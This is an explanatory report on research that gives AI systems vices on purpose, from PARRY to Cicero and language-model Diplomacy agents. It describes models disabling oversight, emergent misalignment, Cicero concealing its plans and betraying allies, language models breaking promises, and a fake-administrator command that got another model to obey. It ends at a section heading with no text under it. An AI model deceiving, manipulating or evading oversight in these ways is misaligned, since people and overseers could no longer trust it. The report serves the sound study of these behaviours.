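# Building AI that deliberately imitates human vices: what the research has taught and what it risks

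## What it means to give an AI a human vice, and why researchers do it

Researchers sometimes deliberately build AI systems that lie, bluff, manipulate, hate or favour their own group, in order to study the failing itself or the games, societies and people it affects. The practice is much older than today's language models, which learn to write by training on large amounts of text. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Paranoia is an illness rather than, strictly, a vice, but PARRY's output was suspicious, evasive and hostile. Colby's procedure, which recurs in many later studies, was to write down a theory of the trait, build it into a machine, and see whether experts recognised the result.

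Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, invented a post-office clerk of 28 who had attacked a bookmaker over an unpaid bet and now feared revenge from the underworld. The program searched each sentence the interviewer typed for signs of ill will. A humiliating or controlling remark raised a variable called anger, a physical threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. Anger and fear ran from 0 to 20 and rose by the rule

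new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

where r is a percentage that depends on the provocation. An insult with an r of 25%, say, lifts anger from 0 to 5, but from 12 only to 14. After each exchange anger fell by 1 and fear by 0.3, while mistrust fell by just 0.05, so an interviewer who had once given offence could hardly win the patient back. High anger led to counterattack, high fear and mistrust to withdrawal. The program then picked its reply, for the most part, from sentences its makers had written beforehand.

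Colby wanted a theory of paranoia explicit enough that a test could refute it, because he thought the existing theories were too vague. He proposed that paranoid thinking serves to ward off humiliation. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975) derives a testable prediction from this: people who become less sensitive to humiliation should become less paranoid. Colby also suggested that students could practise interviewing PARRY for hours, and learn which questions make a patient break off, before they met anyone who was ill.

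For the main test, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Another 33 psychiatrists rated the transcripts. Leaving out ties, the judges found PARRY more paranoid than the patient in 15 of 35 comparisons. PARRY came out as more paranoid than the patients with its variables turned up, and less paranoid with them turned down. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, then told new judges that one transcript in each pair came from a machine and asked which. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists chose correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing.

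That result became famous, but Colby himself weakened it. *Validation* (1974), his draft chapter on the tests, reports an experiment with RANDOM-PARRY, which used the same stock of sentences but picked them at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. It passed too, with 34 of 69 psychiatrists identifying it correctly. Only ratings of particular symptoms distinguished the two versions. For "thought disorder", on a scale from 0 to 9, the random version scored 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and the patients 2.99. So the rules for choosing a reply had some effect, but much of PARRY's success may have come from the sentences alone, an objection Colby granted was weighty. A convincing imitation of a vice is therefore weak evidence about how the vice works, especially when it comes from a language model, whose training text includes an enormous number of convincing villains.

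### Deception, lying and persuasion

Much current worry about AI concerns vices that no one intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites tests in which models from five families disabled oversight or slipped errors into their work, though no one had trained them to deceive. When researchers build in a vice deliberately, by contrast, they choose the trait, control its strength and know in advance that it is there. The two cases can overlap, because a model trained on a single narrow fault can develop others that no one chose, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

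Deception is the vice that turns up most often in this work, and the hardest to pin down in a machine, because it is unclear whether a program intends or believes anything. An earlier review led by Starace covered 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games; 39% of them gave no formal definition at all. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues supplied one in 2023 that refers only to behaviour. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

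1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true and would act differently if it observed φ to be false. It causes an outcome intentionally if it chooses a course of action because of that outcome. This is the case if some other course would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

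*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this definition to a small war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9, and only S knows whether it is strong. S defends or retreats, and T sees this move before deciding whether to attack. T benefits from attacking only if S is weak. S earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). If a weak S retreats, it reveals its weakness, T attacks, and S earns 1 point. If it defends, T does not attack and S earns 2. S therefore always defends, and when it is weak, T acts on the false belief that it is strong. A weak S defends in order to prevent an attack, since it would have retreated and earned 3 points had T been certain not to attack. S also does not believe that it is strong, since it would defend either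 way. S's behaviour therefore meets all three conditions, even though S makes no statements.

The third condition is hard to state precisely, though. Starace and colleagues restate it for algorithms, adding that the algorithm's behaviour would differ if φ were true. Read literally, that version excludes the bluff in the war game, because S defends whether it is weak or strong. Other definitions leave out intention. Under the one in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. That suits deception that emerges without anyone asking for it. For a vice someone built in, the stricter definition, which requires intention, is usually workable because the designer's purpose is on record.

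A lie is narrower than deception. It is a statement that the speaker treats as false and makes in order to be believed. Take a character in a computer game whose program stores the fact that the treasure lies to the west:

- It lies if it tells the player that the treasure is in the east.
- It deceives without lying if it remarks, truthfully, that most travellers take the eastern road, so that the player goes east.
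- It merely persuades if it argues for the western road, because persuasion means changing what someone believes or does, and here the program acts on the same claim it promotes.

Starace and Soule built a game character to mislead other AI agents. 95.8% of its deception relied on misdirection rather than invention, so a fact-checker would have missed nearly all of it.

### Four ways of building a vice in

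The methods differ most in what they leave behind.

A designer can train a game-playing agent to show a vice without ever mentioning the vice. The designer sets a score and lets the agent play round after round, reinforcing whatever raises it, a method called reinforcement learning. If bluffing raises the score, the agent learns to bluff, as it did when Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent to play S. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, so undoing the vice requires changing the incentive and training again. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways to do this. One removed S's influence over T's decision during training, so that bluffing no longer raised S's score. The other checked each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejected the deceptive ones. Both produced an honest player in the war game. In a second game,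 where S could score only by informing T, the first method left the agent with nothing to learn. Both games are simple enough to solve on paper, and the checking method goes through every possible state of the game, which would be impractical in a large one.

Persona prompting takes far less work. The researcher writes instructions telling a language model what character to play. The model itself doesn't change, and deleting the instructions removes the character. However, the model may play the character poorly. Safety training makes released models helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm, and *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that they play villains badly. The study tested models on 800 characters at four moral levels and used language models to grade how faithful each performance was. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most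 of the drop came between flawed but decent characters (3.14) and plain egoists (2.71), so the difficulty starts with selfishness, well before cruelty. When asked to play a schemer, the models often produced someone openly aggressive instead.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which alters the weights, the numerical settings that determine what the model does. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) shifted models toward antisocial personality traits with as few as 36 questionnaire items. Fine-tuning can also change behavior the researcher didn't intend to change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly,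 the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank.

Researchers disagree about how easily fine-tuning can be undone. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned (malicious, illegal or unethical) answers to 0.1%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports low rates in three smaller models after most kinds of corrective training. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces much of the apparent speed of such repairs to the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model that had received 10,000 corrective examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it still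 misbehaved substantially on two of them when the prompt resembled its original coding data. Corrective training evidently suppresses a fine-tuned vice on ordinary tests, but it is much harder to establish whether the vice is gone.

Activation steering works on the model while it runs. As a language model writes, it passes long lists of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sets out the usual recipe: collect responses that show a trait and responses that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract. The difference is a vector v, a direction that stands for the trait. The researcher then replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

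h + αv

where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The weights stay as they were, so setting α to zero undoes everything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that software can extract such a vector from nothing more than a description of the trait in plain language.

Steering is less effective at removing a vice that fine-tuning has introduced. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, and steering it toward honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the variant. Steering can also have the side effect of changing which requests a model refuses. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* when they added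 trait vectors during fine-tuning, a technique meant to keep the trait out of the weights.

### Why build the vice at all

One reason researchers give AI vices is to make simulations realistic, since a society made up entirely of polite, honest agents is a poor model of any real one. The results of Yi and colleagues suggest that safety-trained models tend to play this kind of agent. Their study was about fiction, but the point also applies to any simulation that needs a convincing egoist.

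Another reason to give an AI a vice is that some experiments are safer on a machine. Colby's students could offend PARRY without hurting anyone. Lulla and colleagues measured antisocial traits in 318 people and then induced the same traits in language models, where a researcher can vary one thing at a time and examine the model's internals. How much this teaches about people depends on whether the models are antisocial for similar reasons, and Colby's random version of PARRY is a reason not to assume they are.

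Researchers often give game-playing AI a vice simply to help it win. The best policy for S in the war game is deceptive, and an agent that cannot bluff plays worse. Concealment mattered even for Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, whose designers filtered out messages that would have revealed hostile plans.

The reason safety researchers emphasise most is that they need models with known faults to test whether a detector or a cure works. They call a model with a deliberately induced fault a model organism, after the flies and mice used in biology. Wang and colleagues found an internal signal, the "toxic persona", that distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the sound ones. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests found no problem at that level. They concede that this was an easy case because they already knew what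 misbehaviour to look for.

Starace and colleagues go further and argue that no one can develop detection methods without having built a deceptive system, just as no one develops antiviral drugs without studying viruses. This is too strong, even on their own evidence. If deception already appears without anyone asking for it in every family of models tested, researchers can study it without building more deceptive systems. But when a detector flags nothing in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether it missed something, whereas they can if they planted a fault themselves. This is a good reason to plant faults in order to test detectors. It does little to justify building a manipulative agent for some other purpose, even if the project's introduction mentions defence.

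### Dual use and the ways a capability gets out

All of this work is dual-use, a term from biosecurity and weapons control for knowledge or tools that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a character that teaches players to spot manipulation does so by manipulating them. The specific danger is capability leakage, in which a harmful ability spreads beyond the study that produced it.

The simplest route is for someone to download the weights, training data or code and use them elsewhere. An agent trained for the war game can do nothing outside it, but a fine-tuned language model keeps its fault wherever it is copied.

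Starace and Soule built a game character that misleads players by inferring what a player wants, inverting that profile, and offering help suited to the wrong goal. Starace and colleagues judge that moving the program to another setting would take substantial re-engineering, but that the procedure would transfer. They give weight to this in the Deception Research Levels, their proposed scale for grading such projects by risk. They see the same designs in rapport-building game chatbots and in tools for identity theft. This comparison rests on resemblance and doesn't document misuse of the research, though anyone who misused it would have little reason to cite it.

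The ability can also spread unintentionally. A narrow fault in a model can widen into general malice, as with the bad car advice, and a fault can pass between models through text. Wang and colleagues made their training sets by prompting GPT-4o to write incorrect answers. The prompt had no lasting effect on GPT-4o, but the model fine-tuned on those answers developed a lasting fault.

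## Diplomacy-playing agents and the question of honesty

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs one of the great powers of Europe from 1901 onwards. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs about whatever they like, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets simultaneously. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region, ferry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. An attack with no more support than the defence usually ends in a standoff, so a player without allies makes almost no progress. Allies promise to help each other, but no rule obliges them to keep their promises.

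Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that Meta announced in November 2022, is an unusual case in a report on AI with built-in vices, because its designers wanted it to win a game of betrayal while staying mostly honest. They reported that they had succeeded, but other researchers then found broken promises in its games. Meta published enough about how Cicero works to explain how it could betray people even when its messages matched its plans.

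### From a plan to a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages about them. The language model was small even for its time, with 2.7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on 40,408 human games from webDiplomacy.net, which together contained almost 13 million messages.

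A model that only imitated those messages would write like a typical player, whatever Cicero was about to do on the board. To connect messages to moves, the team labeled every message in the training data with an "intent", meaning the moves the sender and recipient would most probably make if the conversation stopped there. The model learned to write messages that matched a given intent, which the planner supplies during play. If the plan has a French army entering Burgundy with English help, the model asks England for support into Burgundy.

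Lying made it unreliable to label each message with what the two players went on to do. When a player promises support and then attacks, that label pairs a friendly message with a hostile plan, and a language model trained on many such pairs would learn to write friendly messages whenever an attack was coming. The team therefore trained the labelling model only on turns in which the players seemed to have kept their word. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, another model estimated for each turn how likely a player was to open the next one with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and the team discarded the 5% of turns that scored highest. The team also ended each conversation with an invented exchange in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the finished labelling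 model got the moves right 97% of the time, against 77% for the simplest version.

Training on "truthful" messages did less than the phrase suggests. The language model still learned from the liars' messages, but the selection labeled them with the moves the liars had promised instead of the moves they made. The resulting model's messages follow whatever plan it receives. Expert players checked its messages in 126 situations and found 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. The planner determined whether the plan was friendly and whether it would still be the plan a minute later.

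### How the planner weighs a promise

The planner first has to predict what six other people will do. It could imitate past human play, but opponents can easily exploit an agent that does only that. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad they agreed Cicero would leave Paris. Such messages appear in the training data only after real agreements, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing and the move is a blunder. An earlier agent learned only by playing against itself, without imitating humans. It was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly among several humans, because it had never learned what human allies expect.

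Cicero's planning method, piKL, combines the two. It predicts that a player will choose action a with probability

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose a, given the board and the conversation so far. Q(a) is the player's expected score from a, averaged over earlier rounds of the calculation. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to τ and the less it favours the actions with the highest Q. Cicero learned to estimate the scores by playing against itself without conversation, with a penalty for straying from human-like moves.

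Suppose a player has promised to leave a border alone. Keeping the promise is worth 0.30 of the total score and breaking it 0.34, and people keep their word 90% of the time after similar conversations. With λ at 0.3, the formula gives an 11% chance of a broken promise, barely above the 10% expected from habit alone. With λ at 0.01, the chance is 86%. Because each opponent's λ is unknown, Cicero draws it from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 and runs 256 rounds of the calculation for each opponent.

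For its own move Cicero follows a different rule. It chooses the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where u(a) is the score it expects if the others play as predicted. Now let Cicero be the player who made the promise:

- Keeping it gives 0.30 + 0.003 × log 0.9, or about 0.2997.
- Breaking it gives 0.34 + 0.003 × log 0.1, or about 0.3331.

Cicero breaks the promise because doing so gains it 0.04, while the penalty for going against human habit is about 0.007. Under this rule, it would give up that gain and keep the promise only if humans in that position were some 600,000 times as likely to keep it as to break it.

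The designers chose a small λ so that Cicero could depart from the usual human move when that move was a poor one. They note that when several actions are worth about the same, the term still favours the one most consistent with the dialogue, so a promise acts as a tie-breaker. They generally used larger values of λ when predicting other players, which means Cicero treated a conversation as more binding on its partners than on itself. Because τ reflects what people usually do rather than what is honourable, the term favours turning on an ally in positions where most people would.

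Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in relation to the current turn and did not model how its words would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A human who breaks a promise in 1903 may have an enemy until 1908. u(a) reflects that consequence at most indirectly, through score estimates that Cicero learned from games without dialogue.

### How honest messages add up to betrayal

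Cicero recomputes its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version when the turn ends. Suppose it is playing France and plans to help England, and its language model writes a truthful message telling England so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England, and the planner assigns the attack a higher value than helping. Cicero attacks at the deadline, and England loses a fleet to a supposed friend, even though every message it received from Cicero matched Cicero's plan when it was written.

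An honest player who changed plans could send a correction, but one of Cicero's filters works against this. Before sending a message, Cicero generates several candidates and screens them. Most of the screening removes nonsense, with a group of 16 classifiers rejecting 53% of all candidates in the live games. Another filter rejects messages that would make Cicero's planned move look less likely. The filter that matters most for honesty takes eight candidates and predicts how the recipient would play after reading each one, and what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the worst three and picks one of the others at random. A message that warned England of the attack would score badly because it would prompt England to defend. The team compared this discretion to not announcing "rock" in a game of rock-paper-scissors, and set the thresholds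 so that the filter would discard messages about 15% of the time.

Cicero's designers thus chose to make it conceal information, but not to make it lie. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, this makes Cicero a deceiver only if it intentionally causes England's decision, which is doubtful. The other conditions are met, since England wrongly believes that its border is safe and Cicero does not act as if it were. Cicero comes close to meeting the intention condition because its filter ranks messages by what England will do after reading them. However, Cicero only avoids the lowest-ranked message, whereas a thorough deceiver would send the highest-ranked one.

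Some messages also failed to match Cicero's plan even at the time it wrote them. The team calibrated the filter for such contradictions on 1,013 messages that included 20 known mismatches, and it caught 65% of those. Keeping up with five-minute negotiations caused further mismatches. The team ran the conversation with each opponent on a separate machine, which restarted a message only when that opponent wrote. A message to England could therefore be based on slightly older information than one to Germany.

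### Forty games against people who did not know

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, came second among the 19 who had played at least five, and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

Users of the website were told that it took part in AI research and that some game modes allowed play against AI agents, but no one told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against one. The researchers said they wanted to see whether the agent could pass as human, and that they expected players to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players had tried to work out which opponent was the bot so that they could attack it. After the 2022 games, the team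 told all the players about Cicero, asked for consent to publish their conversations and gave them a way to contact the researchers. One player had voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but no message during play showed that anyone believed they were facing an AI.

The researchers themselves committed the least disputable deception in the project. They intended Cicero's opponents to believe they were playing against people, and knew this was false. The site's general notice makes this slightly less serious, and the stakes were low, since players could lose only a board game. But Cicero's design also supported the pretence in small ways. One reason the supplement gives for controlling how often Cicero sent messages is that an unnatural rhythm might reveal that it was an AI.

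### The dispute over "largely honest"

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, went further and wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

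For *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues then read the game transcripts and found conduct that the published paper had not mentioned. In one game Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany for an attack through the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone entered the North Sea, and once England was relying on this, it told Germany that everything was ready. It also agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia by attacking. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to turn on it.

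Park and colleagues call the North Sea episode premeditated. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it approached England only after agreeing with Germany to betray England.

Cicero's plans are lists of moves, which it recomputes after every message. None of its components stores a scheme such as "reassure England, then attack". The plan could have been hostile to England while Cicero wrote to Germany, friendly while it wrote to England, and hostile again a moment later. Or the language model could have written a message that did not fit the plan, and the filter could have missed it. The transcripts don't show which of these happened, because they contain the messages and the moves but not the plans.

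So "premeditated" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. But this defence covers only individual messages. If a plan reverses twice within five minutes and ends where it began, few people would call that a change of mind, and someone who changes plans in good faith warns those who depend on the old one. Cicero had a filter that discouraged such warnings. Honesty has to be judged over the whole exchange with England, and a system can fail at it even if each of its parts passes its own test.

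The best-known example of Cicero's apparent dishonesty is also the weakest. Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have made the player trust Cicero more. The answer was false, but Cicero's intents cover only moves on the board, so nothing connected the answer to any fact about where Cicero had been. The language model produced the kind of excuse that human players type. This was closer to confabulation than to a lie, although it helped to maintain the researchers' pretence that Cicero was a person. The designers knew of the problem and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", that tended to introduce invented details about personal life.

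A few striking cases are enough to undermine the "never intentionally backstab" claim. But to judge whether Cicero was "largely honest", someone would have to count how many of the 5,277 messages it sent in the league were dishonest.

### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and three other universities set out to measure whether Cicero won by talking or by moving its pieces well.

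The first experiment consisted of 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, four copies were silent and the other three could send messages. In a third of the games, the three could use English freely. In another third, only messages about moves got through. In the rest, their messages were replaced with random ones from old games. These conditions made no detectable difference to the number of supply centres won. The best condition, messages about moves only, earned 0.2 more centres than random messages, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia earned 2.8 more.

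This shows that Cicero can beat copies of itself without sending sensible messages. It shows less about games with people, because Cicero responds to messages in an unusual way. In Meta's earlier simulations, reported in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, talking more to Cicero hardly affected the outcome, whereas silent agents did very badly against opponents that imitated human players. The decisive test would have a muted Cicero play against humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues list a version of this test as future work, with Cicero limited to messages about moves.

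The researchers ran 24 games between humans and the ordinary Cicero. Each game had two to four human players, who were paid at least $70 a game, and Cicero played the remaining powers. Unlike the people in Meta's games, these players knew that some of the others were bots. Before each negotiation they entered their planned moves. During it they marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie.

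Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. The results by country are more informative. Playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and humans with 1.0. For Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. Cicero and humans did about equally well when playing Italy, which needs careful coordination of armies and fleets.

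To measure honesty, the researchers trained a program to extract the moves mentioned in a message, then compared those moves with the players' orders. A player breaks a commitment if a move it promised is missing from its final orders. Persuasion succeeds if the recipient's final orders contain a move that the sender suggested and the recipient had not planned before the conversation.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
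|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

On these figures, Cicero was more honest than the people it played, which supports Meta's use of "largely", but the result is fragile. Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages per game as a human did, and many of them could not have broken a commitment. Counted per player and game, the difference nearly disappears, at about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for a human. The detector was also crude. It flagged 39 of 4,792 sampled messages, and experts agreed with 20 of those and found 8 more that it had missed. It also misses false promises of friendship or alliance that mention no particular move. People often lie in that way, so the detector probably underestimates the human rate more than Cicero's.

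The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of those from other humans. They were poor judges, correctly spotting just five lies in the messages between humans. Some of their distrust may have come from knowing that bots were in the game. It could also reflect something real that the measure misses, since a player who relies on a friendly neighbour and loses a province feels deceived even if no single sentence was false. The players also lied more often to Cicero than to each other, in about 5% of messages compared with 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest the players believed that Cicero held no grudges.

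These games also bear on Meta's reasons for secrecy. Disclosure changed how people behaved, as Meta had predicted, but it did not stop Cicero from winning. Wongkamjan and colleagues overstate the results when they say that people could now reliably recognise the bot. Their evidence is an identification score (an F-score, where 1 is perfect) that had reached 0.81 by the end of a game, but about two-thirds of a player's opponents were bots, so someone who labelled everyone a bot would also have scored about 0.8.

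The evidence that Cicero won through strategy is therefore solid for games between bots and plausible for games with people, where about one in nine of its attempts at persuasion succeeded, compared with one in five between humans. In the 2022 league, Cicero coordinated support with other players better after negotiating than it would have beforehand, although pairs of humans coordinated better still. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with gaining supply centres within the year, most strongly discussing moves (r = 0.24) and building rapport (r = 0.20). Eventual winners used more of them than losers who held the same number of centres. This doesn't prove that talk caused the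 gains, since good players may simply talk more, but it suggests that Cicero's weaker negotiating was a real disadvantage, which its planning was strong enough to overcome.

### Language models without special training

Cicero needed tens of thousands of human games and a purpose-built planner. Its successors, Richelieu (2024) and DipLLM (2025), still relied on self-play or fine-tuning. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for such training. Its software describes the board in words, lists the legal moves, and lets any ordinary language model negotiate and give orders. A model with 24 billion parameters can finish a game for about a dollar.

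In the main comparison, each model played France 20 times against six copies of the same small opponent, Devstral-Small. The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Google's small Gemma 3 last with 29.4. The models date from the first half of 2025, and considerably stronger ones have appeared since. Changing the prompt raised Devstral-Small's own wins as France from 3 of 10 games to 9 of 10. The first prompt was plain, while the second described its units as conquistadors and every defensive order as a waste.

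The researchers then used GPT-4o to find the promises that four models made over eight games each and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Mistral-Small and Qwen3 in between. No one had asked the models to deceive. They mostly kept promises to stay neutral or not to attack, but broke roughly 60% to 78% of their promises to support someone or join an offensive.

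These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, most of which promise nothing, while Duffy and colleagues divided by promises. A broken promise is also not always a betrayal. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and errors were especially common in support orders, the kind the models most often failed to deliver. Two runs of the judge on the same messages agreed 84% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The models kept the promises that restricted them least, which Duffy and colleagues interpret as an "emergent understanding of strategic cost". Incompetence would produce some of the same pattern, because a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing but must submit a valid order to keep a promise of support.

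The software gives each model a private diary for recording its strategy, which should make it possible to distinguish lies from mistakes and changes of mind. A model that promises support when its diary already contains a plan to attack is lying in the full sense, but not if the diary shows that it intended to help and its order then failed. The published measure compares promises only with orders, so it can't distinguish these cases. The argument about Cicero stalled on the same problem.

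Another result suggests that negotiation can restrain a strong player. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the researchers switched off negotiation, but by an insignificant 0.65 when they allowed it. In the games with negotiation, o3 stayed on good terms with the other players throughout, even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 passed up territory to keep its promises, which Cicero would almost never do under its final rule. However, the comparison covers only two models, and the explanation is a guess.

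In another experiment, the researchers did build in the vice, with a one-line instruction. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by one particular method. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lying and apologising sincerely both worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The researchers reported success rates of 11% for lies and 31% for a fake administrator's command that ordered the recipient to obey. The command exploits a weakness in how language models follow instructions, which people do not share. Since an honest apology also did well, the experiment gives little support to the idea that a persuader has to lie.

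### The release and the fear of misuse

Meta published Cicero's code and, according to its newsroom notice *CICERO* (2022), the trained models. It withheld the players' messages but invited researchers to apply for access. The company presented Diplomacy as a "safe sandbox" for studying how people and AI interact.

The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* says that a machine that can reason about people's goals and persuade them is a powerful tool that "could be easily misused", and recalls the criticism Facebook received for an experiment on its users' emotions. Cicero's developers raised a similar concern in their supplement, writing that their method of steering a conversation towards a planned move might one day help to teach someone a skill or to cheat them out of money. They had not identified Cicero as a bot during its 40 games, but they called for more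 research on detecting machine-written text, and on rules requiring bots to identify themselves, before anyone used such technology in the real world.

Wongkamjan and colleagues could later run Cicero, record its plans and have it play informed volunteers only because Meta had published it and given them access to the human games. Their study revealed more about Cicero's honesty than the anonymous league had, without misleading any players about the presence of bots. The league's secrecy had narrower benefits. It prevented players from affecting the score by hunting for the bot, and it provided evidence that Cicero could pass as human in fast games when nobody was looking for a machine.

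Cicero was of little use for fraud. Its language model bases its messages on a list of Diplomacy moves, and its planner needs a board, a score and a large stock of human games to imitate. A swindler would have to replace each of these. Cicero also lagged behind humans at persuasion, the ability that worried people most. Its design could transfer more easily than the program itself, since choosing a goal, predicting the listener's reaction and withholding whatever would hurt the plan also work outside board games. But by 2025 a swindler no longer needed that design, as the models in Duffy and colleagues' experiment tried to deceive their opponents when simply told to lie.

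## Bluffing and hidden-role games

Cicero did well at Diplomacy while mostly telling the truth, but poker players have to bluff. If a player bets only on good cards, opponents soon learn to fold to those bets. A small example shows how much bluffing the game requires.

### The arithmetic of a bluff

Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. Ben's card beats a low one and loses to a high one. Ann looks at her card and may bet two more chips. If she doesn't bet, the player with the better card wins the pot. If she does, Ben can fold or call. If he folds, Ann wins the pot. If he calls, he adds two chips too, and the player with the better card wins the pot.

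Suppose Ann bets only when her card is high. Ben notices and folds to every bet. Ann wins the two-chip pot half the time, an average of one chip per hand, which only covers her stake. Now suppose she always bets. Ben always calls, so she gains four chips with a high card and loses two with a low one. That also averages one chip, so she breaks even again.

She makes a profit somewhere in between. A call costs Ben two chips and can win him four, so it pays only if more than a third of Ann's bets are bluffs. Ann reaches exactly a third by betting on every high card and on half of her low ones:

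- If Ben always folds, she wins two chips in three hands out of four, or 1.5 on average.
- If Ben always calls, she gains four chips in half of the hands and loses two in a quarter of them, which is also 1.5.

After her stake, Ann earns half a chip per hand whatever Ben does. For a pot P and a bet B, the share of bets that should be bluffs is

B / (P + 2B)

Ann should bluff at this rate even if she wishes Ben well. Ben may know the rate, but he doesn't know which bets are bluffs. When he folds to one, he acts as he would have if he had seen a high card in her hand.

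### Solly at Liar's Poker

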